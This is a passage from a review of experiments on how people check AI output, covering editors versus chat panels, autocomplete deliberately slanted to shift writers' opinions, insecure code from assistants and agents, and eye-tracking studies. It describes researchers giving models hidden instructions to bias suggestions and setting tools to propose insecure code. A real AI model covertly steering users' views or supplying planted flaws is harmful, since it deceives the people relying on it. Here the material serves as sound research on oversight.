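In *Beyond chat* (Ocampo, Bown and Grace, 2025), 23 visitors to a Sydney museum wrote short science-fiction stories with GPT-3.5 in June 2023. Twelve had only a chat panel, while 11 also had an editor in which both they and the model could write. The model had to return the entire text to make even a small change.

People with the editor were more likely to say that the story contained their own words, while those with only the chat panel more often said that the AI had done most of the work. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, and some of them may have arisen because only one group had a document to type in.

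The team's 2024 follow-up is more informative about how people check the output, although it had no chat-only group. Twenty-five people used an improved editor with GPT-4o, which could now change single words or passages. Most enjoyed it, but some couldn't tell what the model had changed. One was unsure at the end which parts were their own. Another had to read the text slowly to find the changes, and a third wanted a list of them to make double-checking the model's work easier.

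All three said they had done most of the writing themselves. Knowing a text well may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems when a model rewrites it without marking the changes. But this evidence comes from a few people's comments about creative writing, where there are few facts to get wrong. Ocampo and colleagues asked about involvement, authorship and enjoyment, and did not test whether anyone missed an error.

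### Text that arrives without being chosen

*Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022) compared two in-place designs that differ in what happens if the writer does nothing. Eighteen people used their phones to write a birthday email and a holiday story with GPT-2, a much weaker model than today's. In one design, GPT-2 offered three phrases of eight to twelve words and added one only if the writer tapped it. In the other, it added a word every second until the writer stopped it. Participants also wrote both texts without AI.

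| Average per text, unless noted | No AI | Suggestion list | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backspaces | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Backspaces in a row | 3.0 | 3.6 | 13.1 |
| Length in characters | 260 | 340 | 338 |
| Writing time in seconds | 146 | 189 | 212 |
| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Median sense of authorship, out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

With continuous text, people pressed backspace more than half as many times as there were characters in the finished text. They would have deleted much less if they had kept whatever the model wrote just because it was already there.

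The backspaces do not show that people checked the text more closely, however. A writer can reject a phrase in the list without pressing a key, but has to delete continuous text to reject it. The mistakes were also easy to recognise, because people know what they did on holiday and GPT-2 often wrote something different. A swapped digit in an otherwise suitable sentence would give them far less reason to stop.

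With continuous text, people were also less satisfied and felt less like the author, even though they typed twice as much as with the list. Lehmann and colleagues concluded that authorship depends on the kind of work people do, not just the amount. Their study measured editing effort, authorship and satisfaction. It did not include a chat panel or count the unwanted text that remained at the end.

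People can choose from a suggestion list without reading much of it. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes an editor that divides a long document into a tree of smaller parts, limits each AI edit to one part and asks the writer to confirm it. Participants compared it with Google Docs, where the AI had sometimes inserted text in the wrong place. They liked TreeWriter's highlighted changes, but many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely. The study relied on self-reports and did not count errors, but the answers suggest that confirming an edit can become as automatic as pressing Tab.

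### When the user edits the model's answer

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) studies the reverse arrangement, in which a person edits the model's text. Normally, a user who finds a mistake in a chat reply sends a message about it, and the model rewrites the whole reply. With in-place feedback, the user corrects the mistake in the reply itself and deletes any later text that depended on it. The model then continues from the corrected text.

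Most of the tests had no human participants. One AI model, which knew the right answer, pointed out an error, and another made the correction. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 10% before any feedback. After nine rounds, it had solved 69% with in-place feedback and 46% with ordinary messages. When the researchers edited the reply in the same way but sent it back as a message, with the earlier conversation attached, the model solved 61%. Correcting the reply directly and removing old mistakes from the conversation therefore both seem to help.

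Choi and colleagues also asked 15 people who had written research papers to refine AI summaries of papers they knew. Participants rated in-place feedback higher than messages on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue. They gave the highest ratings to a version with both. Some liked to restructure with messages first and then fix details by hand.

Participants complained that when they asked for changes by message, the model repeated mistakes they had already corrected, changed parts they hadn't mentioned and undid earlier edits, so they had to read every new draft from start to end. If the manager sends a chat message about "41%" and receives a new letter, the manager has to check the rest of it again. If the manager corrects the figure directly and the model continues from there, everything before the correction stays the same. Some participants noticed small changes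 in the sentences after their corrections.

This is an advantage of editing in place, but only after somebody has found the error. The automated tests supplied the errors, and participants in the human study rated their satisfaction, their fatigue and how well the model followed corrections. Neither measured how many mistakes people missed. Less tiring corrections might leave people with more energy to look for mistakes, or might encourage them to stop rereading. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

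### A direct test with planted errors

In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), participants wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that researchers had set up to insert spelling and grammar errors at a set rate. But the experiment compared two explanations of how the assistant worked, not two interfaces.

The same method could compare suggested edits with a chat panel that allows normal pasting, if the planted errors included false figures as well as misspellings. If the true catch rates were 60% in one interface and 50% in the other, researchers would need about 385 planted errors per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That means 39 people per group if each person sees ten errors, and more in practice, because someone who catches one error is likely to catch others.

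## Experiments with slanted autocomplete suggestions

In other experiments, researchers have people write a short text on a disputed question while grey autocomplete suggestions at the cursor favour one side. They measure how one-sided the finished text is, and ask the writers what they think about the question and whether the suggestions seemed balanced. A writer who reads the suggestions critically ought to notice that nearly all of them favour the same side. The main experiments had more than 1,000 participants each, far more than the comparisons of writing interfaces, but they mostly compare autocomplete with writing unaided.

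### Posts about social media

The method comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The others got autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which had been given a hidden instruction to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and each press of Tab accepted one word.

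Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Writers with slanted suggestions were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the view the suggestions favoured. Their own opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had seen suggestions favouring social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

The posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, and the opinions people reported in the survey by about 0.2. The two measures are too different to compare exactly, but the gap suggests that some people submitted posts more one-sided than their own views.

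One possible reason is that participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work and wanted to finish. Only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the model, so most participants did not simply press Tab until they had five sentences. But posts written in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 points towards the model's side, on a scale from -1 to 1, while those that took four to six minutes moved 0.20. Haste may explain part of the effect. But accepting suggestions also saves time, so the quickest writers would have more of the model's opinions in their posts even if they had read every word. People who took longer did not necessarily care more, because nothing depended on how well they argued.

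### Essays on public policy

In March 2026, several of the same researchers published a follow-up in Science Advances, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues). It contains two experiments, which Dolan (2026) described in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the slanted autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the pro-testing position than unaided writers. A half-point shift would result if half the group moved by one step and the rest did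 not move.

In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how each person's views had changed. People who got slanted suggestions moved towards the model's side, but those who wrote alone did not.

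About 30% of the people with autocomplete in the testing experiment accepted none of the suggested text, yet their attitudes also shifted. They chose not to accept any, so they may have differed from the unaided writers to begin with. But in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the suggestions accepted fewer of them. If the same was true in the testing experiment, the people who accepted nothing would have started out more opposed to testing than average, which would make self-selection a less likely explanation for their shift towards it.

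These writers would have a perfect catch rate, but a suggestion can affect even a writer who refuses it. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes people who judge the model's ideas instead of developing their own and do not notice the influence.

Nobody knows how long the shift lasts, because both experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing. Jakesch and colleagues expected the shift in their participants to be temporary. How long it lasts may not matter for the document itself, since the manager's letter reaches the board long before any effect on the manager wears off. A lasting shift would matter more for later documents, if people are less critical of suggestions that match their existing beliefs.

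### The same arguments as a list

Another group in the experiment on testing read a fixed list of the model's arguments in favor of testing, then wrote without autocomplete. Their attitudes shifted less than those of people who got the arguments as autocomplete suggestions, though Dolan does not say by how much.

This comparison comes closest of any in these experiments to isolating the effect of the interface. Unlike the unaided writers, both groups saw arguments for testing, but one saw them at the cursor and the other saw them in a list. The list was less persuasive, which suggests that the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect.

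Still, the list differed from autocomplete in several ways at once, and it was not much like a chat panel either.

| | Static list | Autocomplete | Chat-and-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people see the arguments | Before writing | While writing | Usually while writing |
| Whether the text responds to the writer | No | Yes, to the latest words | Yes, to a request |
| How the text gets into the document | The writer types it | One key | Copying or retyping |
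| Tested in the experiment | Yes | Yes | No |

People who read the list may have forgotten some of it by the time they were writing. Others may have skimmed it, whereas autocomplete showed another argument whenever a writer paused. Either would make the list less persuasive even if the arguments' position on the screen made no difference.

A chat panel has the same timing as autocomplete and also responds to the writer, so the effects of chat and autocomplete may differ less than those of the list and autocomplete. Chat could even have the larger effect. Dolan notes that earlier studies had found AI persuasive when it debated people directly, which a chat panel can do and grey text cannot. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same sentence at the same moment, with one group seeing it at the cursor and the other in a side panel. A third group could see it at the cursor but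 have to type it out, which would show whether the Tab key matters.

Williams-Ceci offered three possible reasons why opinions moved. People may adjust their stated opinion to fit what they have just written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from their own text, as an outsider would. Or the arguments for one side may come to mind more easily after the task. The experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart.

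If opinions shift to match what people have written, writers who keep slanted sentences out of their text should be less affected. If opinions shift because one side's arguments come to mind more easily, reading every suggestion closely might strengthen the effect. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits this explanation most easily, although they may also have written one-sided essays in their own words.

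### Who noticed, and what warnings did

Roughly three-quarters of the people given slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments, Dolan reported.

Jakesch and colleagues also asked about balance. Only 10% of people whose views the model agreed with said its suggestions were not reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with, though more than half of the latter group still said they were. Because the question combines two judgements, someone who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided might have called them reasonable and balanced, so the share who noticed some slant could be higher than these figures.

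A slant is also harder to notice than a wrong figure. Suppose autocomplete offers the manager only reasons to keep the clinic open. Each reason may be true, so to detect the slant the manager has to notice that autocomplete never suggests a reason to close the clinic. Failing to notice this resembles the omission errors in Skitka's flight task.

In the experiment on four topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before the task and others right after it. Neither approach reduced the shift, though the researchers had expected that telling people would help. Science News compared the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Writers cannot learn from such a notice which side the next suggestion will favour or what it will leave out.

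The result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But the researchers judged the warnings by their effect on people's attitudes, not on the text people wrote. Warned writers might have rejected more slanted sentences even though their opinions moved as much as anyone's, just as Skitka's students who had learned about automation errors improved in only one respect. Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning has to appear beside the suggestion to work, which would be closer to designs that flag specific edits.

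### Suggestions that contradict a stereotype

How readily people accept slanted suggestions depends on the direction of the slant. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026), 414 people wrote stories on their phones using an on-screen keyboard that imitated an ordinary one. For 340 of them, the keyboard also offered up to three possible next words. Each person continued seven openings, such as one about a new president's first 100 days. For each story, the researchers instructed the model, Meta's Llama 2, to suggest words that either matched a gender stereotype or went against it. The suggestions might steer one person towards writing about a male president and another towards a female one.

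The table shows the ratio of characters of the stereotypical gender to characters of the other gender in what people wrote. For the weddings, the stereotypical choice was an opposite-sex partner.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Suggestions against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
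| Joe's partner | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's partner | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Suggestions that matched the stereotype made no significant difference, because people mostly wrote that way already. The ratio of men to women among presidents rose from 14.7 to 34.3, but each group of stories had only three women, against 44 men in one and 103 in the other. Suggestions against the stereotype had a clear effect in every case except Joe's wedding, though stereotypical characters still outnumbered the others. From these results, Baumler and Daumé estimated that if a model suggested men and women equally often, only about a quarter of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women.

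The reason is that writers rejected words that would make the president or the detective a woman more often than words that would make the character a man. In the social media experiment, people similarly accepted more suggestions when the model agreed with them. So writers do judge suggestions at the cursor, at least when these clash with what they had in mind. It is less clear that they judge suggestions that fit their expectations. Rejecting a female president also shows a preference rather than a check for errors, because a female president in a story is not a mistake.

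Of the participants who had suggestions, 28.5% took more than 90% of the words in at least one story from them, which triggered a reminder on the keyboard. Participants with only elementary English overrode the model less often than everybody else. The researchers had begun the stories and the writers had no stake in them, so people may have followed the suggestions more readily than they would in a letter of their own.

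### A slant that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model which way to lean. Commercial autocomplete will seldom be so one-sided, and the effects in ordinary use could be much smaller. (Jakesch and colleagues pointed out that they could also build up, since people use the same assistant every day.)

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested autocomplete from GPT-4o without instructing the model to favour either of the two cultures studied. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, and gave 65 of them the suggestions. Participants wrote at least 50 words in English about their favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The suggestions were still slanted, as the first food suggested was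 always pizza or sushi and the first festival was always Christmas.

With autocomplete, essays by Indians and Americans became more alike. The average similarity between them rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Autocomplete moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than it moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing, although both effects were small. The researchers also trained a program to guess the writer's country. For the leave emails, it was right 82.9% of the time when people wrote alone and 60% when they had suggestions. Always guessing India would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions.

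Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because people who accept phrases from the same model will sound alike. GPT-4o wrote about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' assisted essays and 42% in the Americans'. The significance tests also treat every pair of essays as a separate observation, although each essay appears in many pairs, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

None of the Indian participants wrote about the first public figure the model proposed, who was almost always Western. They knew who their favourite celebrity was, so they kept typing until the right name appeared or wrote it themselves. But they accepted vaguer changes. Essays about Diwali written without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while assisted ones tended towards sweets, gifts and family gatherings. None of this was false, so writers had nothing in particular to object to.

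Three Indian participants with autocomplete named sushi as their favourite food and none of those without it did, but this difference could be due to chance. If three of the 60 would have chosen sushi anyway, all three would have landed in the autocomplete group about one time in five.

The logs from this experiment also make the catch rate harder to interpret. Participants saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 12.3% of them. Of the rejected suggestions, 68.8% disappeared within half a second because the writer had kept typing. These made up about 60% of all suggestions, and the writers may not have read most of them. If one had contained a false figure, the log would have recorded a rejected error even if the writer had not noticed it. A fast typist could therefore have a high catch rate with autocomplete without checking anything, so a comparison with chat would be misleading unless researchers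 also recorded which suggestions people had read.

Writers may approve of text that changes how they come across even when they object to the change in principle. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), which had 1,501 writers, AI assistance made people seem more opinionated to readers. Most writers did not want AI to make their political stances seem more extreme, yet they routinely preferred the AI's writing to their own and endorsed it as reflecting their views. They may not have noticed the difference, or they may have accepted it for the sake of better prose.

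### Slanted suggestions and false ones

The experiments can show only a limited amount about scrutiny because they tested slanted opinions rather than factual errors. Someone who accepts the claim that social media brings people together has not made a mistake, even if the model had instructions to argue that side. They may have changed their mind after carefully considering a new argument. Without a set of wrong suggestions that writers should have rejected, we can't calculate how often they caught errors.

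Some suggestions, however, contained claims that a writer could have checked. Science News quotes one from the death penalty essays, which continued a participant's sentence by saying that the penalty should be illegal because it "violates the Eighth Amendment", the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the death penalty does not in itself violate the amendment. Many people argue that the court was wrong, but the suggestion presents the point as settled, and a writer who pressed Tab to accept it would do the same.

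Counting how many such claims ended up in the essays would make this research much more relevant to the question of missed errors. The group that read a static list would be especially useful, because they had to type any claim they used. If they left out more of the doubtful claims than the autocomplete group did, that would be evidence that inserting text at the cursor weakens checking as well as persuading writers.

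Writers more readily accepted suggestions that matched their own views or a stereotype, so they may also find it harder to catch a false claim that suits them. A manager who hopes to impress the hospital board might accept "41%" without checking it but question "4%", though both are wrong. If so, an experiment that planted only unwelcome errors would make people look more careful than they are.

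## Experiments on errors and security flaws in assisted code

Code is better suited than opinion writing to research on missed errors, because researchers can often prove that code is wrong. They can test the finished program on inputs with known answers and inspect it for security flaws that the tests don't cover. If they also know what the AI suggested, they can check whether a faulty suggestion remained in the program.

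Suppose the clinic has a program that looks up a patient's waiting time by surname. A tester types "Smith" and gets the right record. But if the program inserts whatever the user types straight into a database command, an attacker could type part of a command instead of a name and get every patient's record. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, after SQL, the language the commands are written in. Someone who checks AI code only by running it on ordinary names will miss the flaw, however carefully they read the results.

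A secure program doesn't prove that its author checked anything, since people can copy secure code without reading it.

### Two early comparisons with no AI

Two experiments from 2022 used versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short security-related tasks. The researchers scored five of the tasks. They randomly assigned 33 people to have an AI assistant in a separate pane, from which they could copy code, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

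| Task | Fully secure answers with AI | Fully secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a person to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 36% of the AI group left an SQL injection flaw, compared with 7% of those without AI. The C task provides little evidence about how closely people checked the output, because the assistant often answered in JavaScript and nobody copied its output directly.

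The overall evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. After the researchers adjusted for programming experience, student status and security courses, the AI group's odds of a secure answer were about half the other group's, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). No single task in this analysis showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

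People with the AI also rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. Some checked only whether the code worked. One participant got an error message from the assistant's signing code, worked out that a line was missing, wrote tests, and submitted the code when it passed them, although it was still insecure.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found less cause for concern in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory can become security flaws. Half the students had AI autocomplete suggestions in grey text, and half had no AI. Three of the researchers then read all the submissions together and marked the flaws.

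The students with autocomplete had fewer severe flaws per line of code. The researchers also tested whether they could rule out an increase of more than 10% in this rate. They ruled it out for functions that compiled, meaning that the computer could turn them into a runnable program (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The researchers chose the 10% as a limit for the test, but *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports it as a measured increase.

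The result also depends on how the flaws are counted. The autocomplete group averaged 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled, compared with 2.09 in the other group. More of its functions compiled, so its code contained 451 severe flaws in total, compared with 290. Someone deciding whether to run these programs might care more about the totals than about the rate per line.

Sandoval and colleagues traced each flaw in the autocomplete group's code to its origin. AI suggestions accounted for about 34% of the lines and 36% of the flaws, so the students and the model introduced flaws at similar rates.

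The paper reports that 24 students received 230 suggestions containing one particular flaw, in which a program may keep using memory it has already released, and accepted 53 of them. All 24 had the flaw in their finished files. Some had written it themselves, and others had accepted it at least once after rejecting it elsewhere. The 77% rejection rate is therefore not a reliable measure of how often students noticed the flaw. They may have rejected a suggestion simply because they wanted to type something else, as when participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study typed past autocomplete suggestions within half a second.

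### Autocomplete and chat with the same tasks

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) varied where the AI's code appeared, which neither of those experiments did. It had 243 participants, most of them computer science students. One group had no AI, three had grey autocomplete, and four had a chat panel with a copy button. One of the chat groups was added later and was not part of the random assignment. Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could, and a task counted as complete when the code passed a set of private tests.

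People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5, through autocomplete or chat, took 78 seconds less, while those with CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model, took 10 seconds more. No group completed significantly more tasks than the group without AI. For a given model, people performed about as well with autocomplete as with chat, but rated chat much more helpful.

Placement could still affect how many errors people miss, despite this result, because participants could run the tests and resubmit as often as they liked. A failed test would reveal a mistake they had overlooked. Someone who accepted a faulty suggestion and fixed it after two failed attempts would get the same credit, only later, as someone who had spotted the fault immediately. The tests also did not check for security flaws.

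The interfaces also differed in other ways. Autocomplete had access to the code in the editor and appeared whenever someone paused for two seconds, whereas the chat model received only what people typed to it. The researchers also used different versions of each model for the two interfaces.

Mozannar and colleagues released their logs, which include the AI's output and a copy of each person's code saved every 15 seconds. Another team could use these to count how many faulty suggestions people accepted and how many they later repaired. The team would have to exclude the many autocomplete suggestions that stopped in the middle of a function, because an incomplete function can't be tested by itself.

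### Short completions and whole snippets

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, tested 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten had a completion tool that suggested the next piece of code as they typed. Another ten had a generation tool. They typed a description into the code file, and the tool displayed a whole snippet in a pop-up window, which they could use or ignore. The last ten had no AI tool. The researchers had set up both tools to suggest insecure code but did not tell the developers.

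Each developer encrypted some text, wrote a database query and ran a system command. The researchers examined four security points in this code, two of them in the encryption task. The table shows how many developers got each point wrong, and how many of those mistakes came from the tool.

| Security point | No tool: wrong | Completion: wrong | Completion: from the tool | Generation: wrong | Generation: from the tool |
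|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 4 | 10 of 10 | 9 |
| Encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 3 | 8 of 10 | 8 |
| Database query | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 | 9 of 10 | 9 |
| System command | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 7 of 10 | 7 |

Across all four points, the generation tool's flaws ended up in the code 33 times out of a possible 40, and the completion tool's flaws did so 13 times. The generation tool is closer to chat-and-copy, since its snippet appeared outside the code and developers copied it in. The separate window did not protect them from the flaws. Most skimmed the snippet and mainly checked whether the program gave the right output.

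The developers with the completion tool were not necessarily more careful. Most began by searching the web, and if they pasted in an example, the tool could not suggest anything. Others typed out an example they had found and ignored suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write. Oh et al. did not report how many insecure suggestions each person saw, so the 13 and the 33 can't be used to calculate how often people caught them.

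The two tools also differed in how much they suggested. A completion might fill in one setting, while a snippet could complete the whole task. But even a short completion could lead people away from a secure choice they had already made. One developer had chosen a secure encryption mode, then accepted the tool's insecure mode while trying to fix an unrelated error.

The group without a tool shows how code can be secure without scrutiny. Four of its members used the same web page, which happened to contain a secure encryption example. Another said he had made his code secure by accident while removing errors. In the database task, nine of the ten wrote an insecure query without AI, so the generation tool changed the source of the flaw but not how many people had it.

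Twelve of the 30 developers worked mainly in security, and they did no better overall than the others. Three of the four security developers with the completion tool accepted its insecure encryption mode, while none of the six other developers with that tool did. Most knew about the risks, but some said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available.

### Do the security findings conflict?

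The four experiments differ in more than their results.

| Study | Where the AI's code appeared | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Separate pane | No AI | Fewer secure answers with AI on four of five tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | At the cursor | No AI | Little difference in severe flaws per line |
| Mozannar and colleagues | At the cursor or in a chat panel | Each other and no AI | Similar performance with either interface |
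| Oh and colleagues | At the cursor or in a pop-up | Each other and no AI | More suggested flaws survived with the pop-up |

The experiments by Perry and colleagues and Sandoval and colleagues agree on C, the only language both tested. Perry and colleagues found similar security with and without AI in C, but they set only one C task, so this is weak evidence. The two experiments appear to disagree overall about whether AI makes code less secure because the clearest harm Perry and colleagues found was in Python and JavaScript, often because people used an insecure library or built a database command unsafely.

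The comparison with no AI also depends on how well people do without it. Students who struggle with memory in C will write many flaws on their own, so an assistant has less room to make their code worse. People encrypting text without AI may find official documentation that recommends a secure method. If they use a worse example from an assistant instead, their code can be less secure even if they read the example as closely as they would have read the documentation.

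In the first, second and fourth rows, the separate window supplied larger pieces of code or was used for different tasks, which may explain why AI code looks safer at the cursor. Only the last two studies varied the interface, and neither gave people the same suggestions in both places. Together, the studies provide no good evidence that in-place editing reduces scrutiny of code, and only weak evidence that it increases it.

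### Errors that an agent has already saved

In those experiments, AI code entered the program only when someone accepted or copied it. The more recent *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits the file directly. In the study, 36 people completed six Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent solved one task correctly, made an obvious error in another that failed the automatic checks, and made a silent error in the third that passed them. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and might miss other mistakes.

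Participants readily found the obvious errors but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent error, they rated their confidence that the code they handed in met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The catch rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is a poor estimate for agents in general. A different set of silent errors could have produced a much higher or lower figure. Still, the experiment measures scrutiny more directly than the earlier ones, because the researchers knew which errors each participant had to find and could see whether the participant had fixed them.

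Many participants checked the agent's work but used generic checks that could not expose the error, and some found evidence of it but misread it. In the model of when checking is worthwhile, these people had a low d, the chance that a check finds the error. The clinic's manager would have the same problem if they tested the waiting-time program only with ordinary surnames. Suggesting a better test would help more than displaying the agent's changes more clearly.

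In the first round, participants caught 28% of the silent errors. They then saw the results for their first three solutions, and in the second round they caught 51%, though their confidence barely changed. Seeing the results may have made them more careful, but practice could also explain the improvement, since no group practised without seeing results.

An obvious error seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop fits the idea that each good result lowers people's estimate of p, the chance that the next one is wrong.

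More skilled programmers caught more silent errors. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. Warning beginners may not be enough, since *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a study in which beginners assumed AI code was correct even after being told that it might contain bugs.

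Dissanayake and colleagues did not test another interface, so it is unknown whether participants would have caught more errors if they had copied the code from a chat. One user in the team's earlier interviews thought so, saying that with copy-and-paste he had gone back and forth with the AI, whereas an agent does everything after one request and "you do not think". His complaint is about how much the agent does by itself as well as where its code goes, so an agent that finished the whole task in a chat panel might have the same effect.

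Professional developers can also miss flaws in an agent's code when nobody points them out. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professionals use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through a command-line tool. The tasks did not mention security, though the researchers had just interviewed the participants about it. Only two caught security problems the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code would let any user change anyone else's profile, and the other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. At least 12 of the 14 left security out of their first request (the paper also gives the number as all 14).

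These numbers don't measure how reliably people catch flaws, because participants chose their own tasks and the AI's code varied. One participant said he was satisfied with the output for a study but wouldn't be at work. The study didn't compare other interfaces, and chat users miss such flaws too. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers often trusted insecure code in altered ChatGPT replies and failed to verify it properly.

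At work, another person often reviews code before it goes into use. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The reviewers may have read the AI-generated code more closely, or it may have needed more correction.

### What stronger models change

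Stronger models make fewer errors, but these experiments don't show whether people catch a larger or smaller share of those that remain. In an early sign of improvement, a 2023 replication study cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. If people had caught 60% of the insecure suggestions before this drop and only about 46% after it, they would have missed about as many as before.

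AI has improved less at writing secure programs than at writing working ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI code, describes a benchmark in which researchers could break into about half of the programs that worked correctly. In another benchmark, most of the working solutions from coding agents were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. Neither benchmark involved people checking the code, so they don't show how much insecure code users would keep.

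Stronger agents also change which errors people see. An agent can run the tests and fix any failures before it hands over the code, which removes the obvious errors and leaves the silent ones. Suppose a weak model makes ten obvious errors and ten silent ones, and a programmer catches nine of the obvious errors and four of the silent ones. The catch rate is 65%, and seven errors remain. If a stronger model makes only five silent errors and the programmer catches two, the catch rate falls to 40%, but only three errors remain. The catch rate falls even though the programmer is just as careful as before and the program is better.

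People may also check less as models improve, but participants in the agent experiment had frequent reminders to check, because four of every six solutions contained an error. Researchers could separate a drop in checking from a change in the kind of errors by planting the same silent error in the work of two agents, one that is often wrong and one that is almost always right. If half the users of each agent got its code in a chat panel and the other half got it as in-place edits, the experiment would also show whether in-place editing matters more as the model improves.

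## Eye tracking, session replays and timing

To learn why users leave errors in a program or letter, researchers track their eyes, play recorded sessions back to them, and time what happens between one suggestion and the next. Counting the errors doesn't show whether the manager never looked at "41%", read it and thought it was right, or meant to check it later and forgot. The studies below show what people do with a suggestion before and after they accept it, but none compares in-place editing with a chat panel.

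### Copilot and a human partner

In an early study, *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), 21 computer science students programmed the game Minesweeper for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 20 with a human partner. With the partner, they spent ten minutes as the driver, who types, and ten as the navigator, who watches and looks for problems. An eye tracker followed their gaze throughout, but only 15 students produced usable recordings.

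The tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Al Madi averaged them for each token, which is a name, number or symbol in the code.

| Average per token | With Copilot | Typing, with a partner | Watching a partner type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Total viewing time | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| Length of first fixation | 273 ms | 284 ms | 279 ms |

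With Copilot, students looked at each token for 16% less time than when they typed with a partner, and 12% less than when they watched a partner type. Al Madi thought this might be a sign of automation bias, and saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection.

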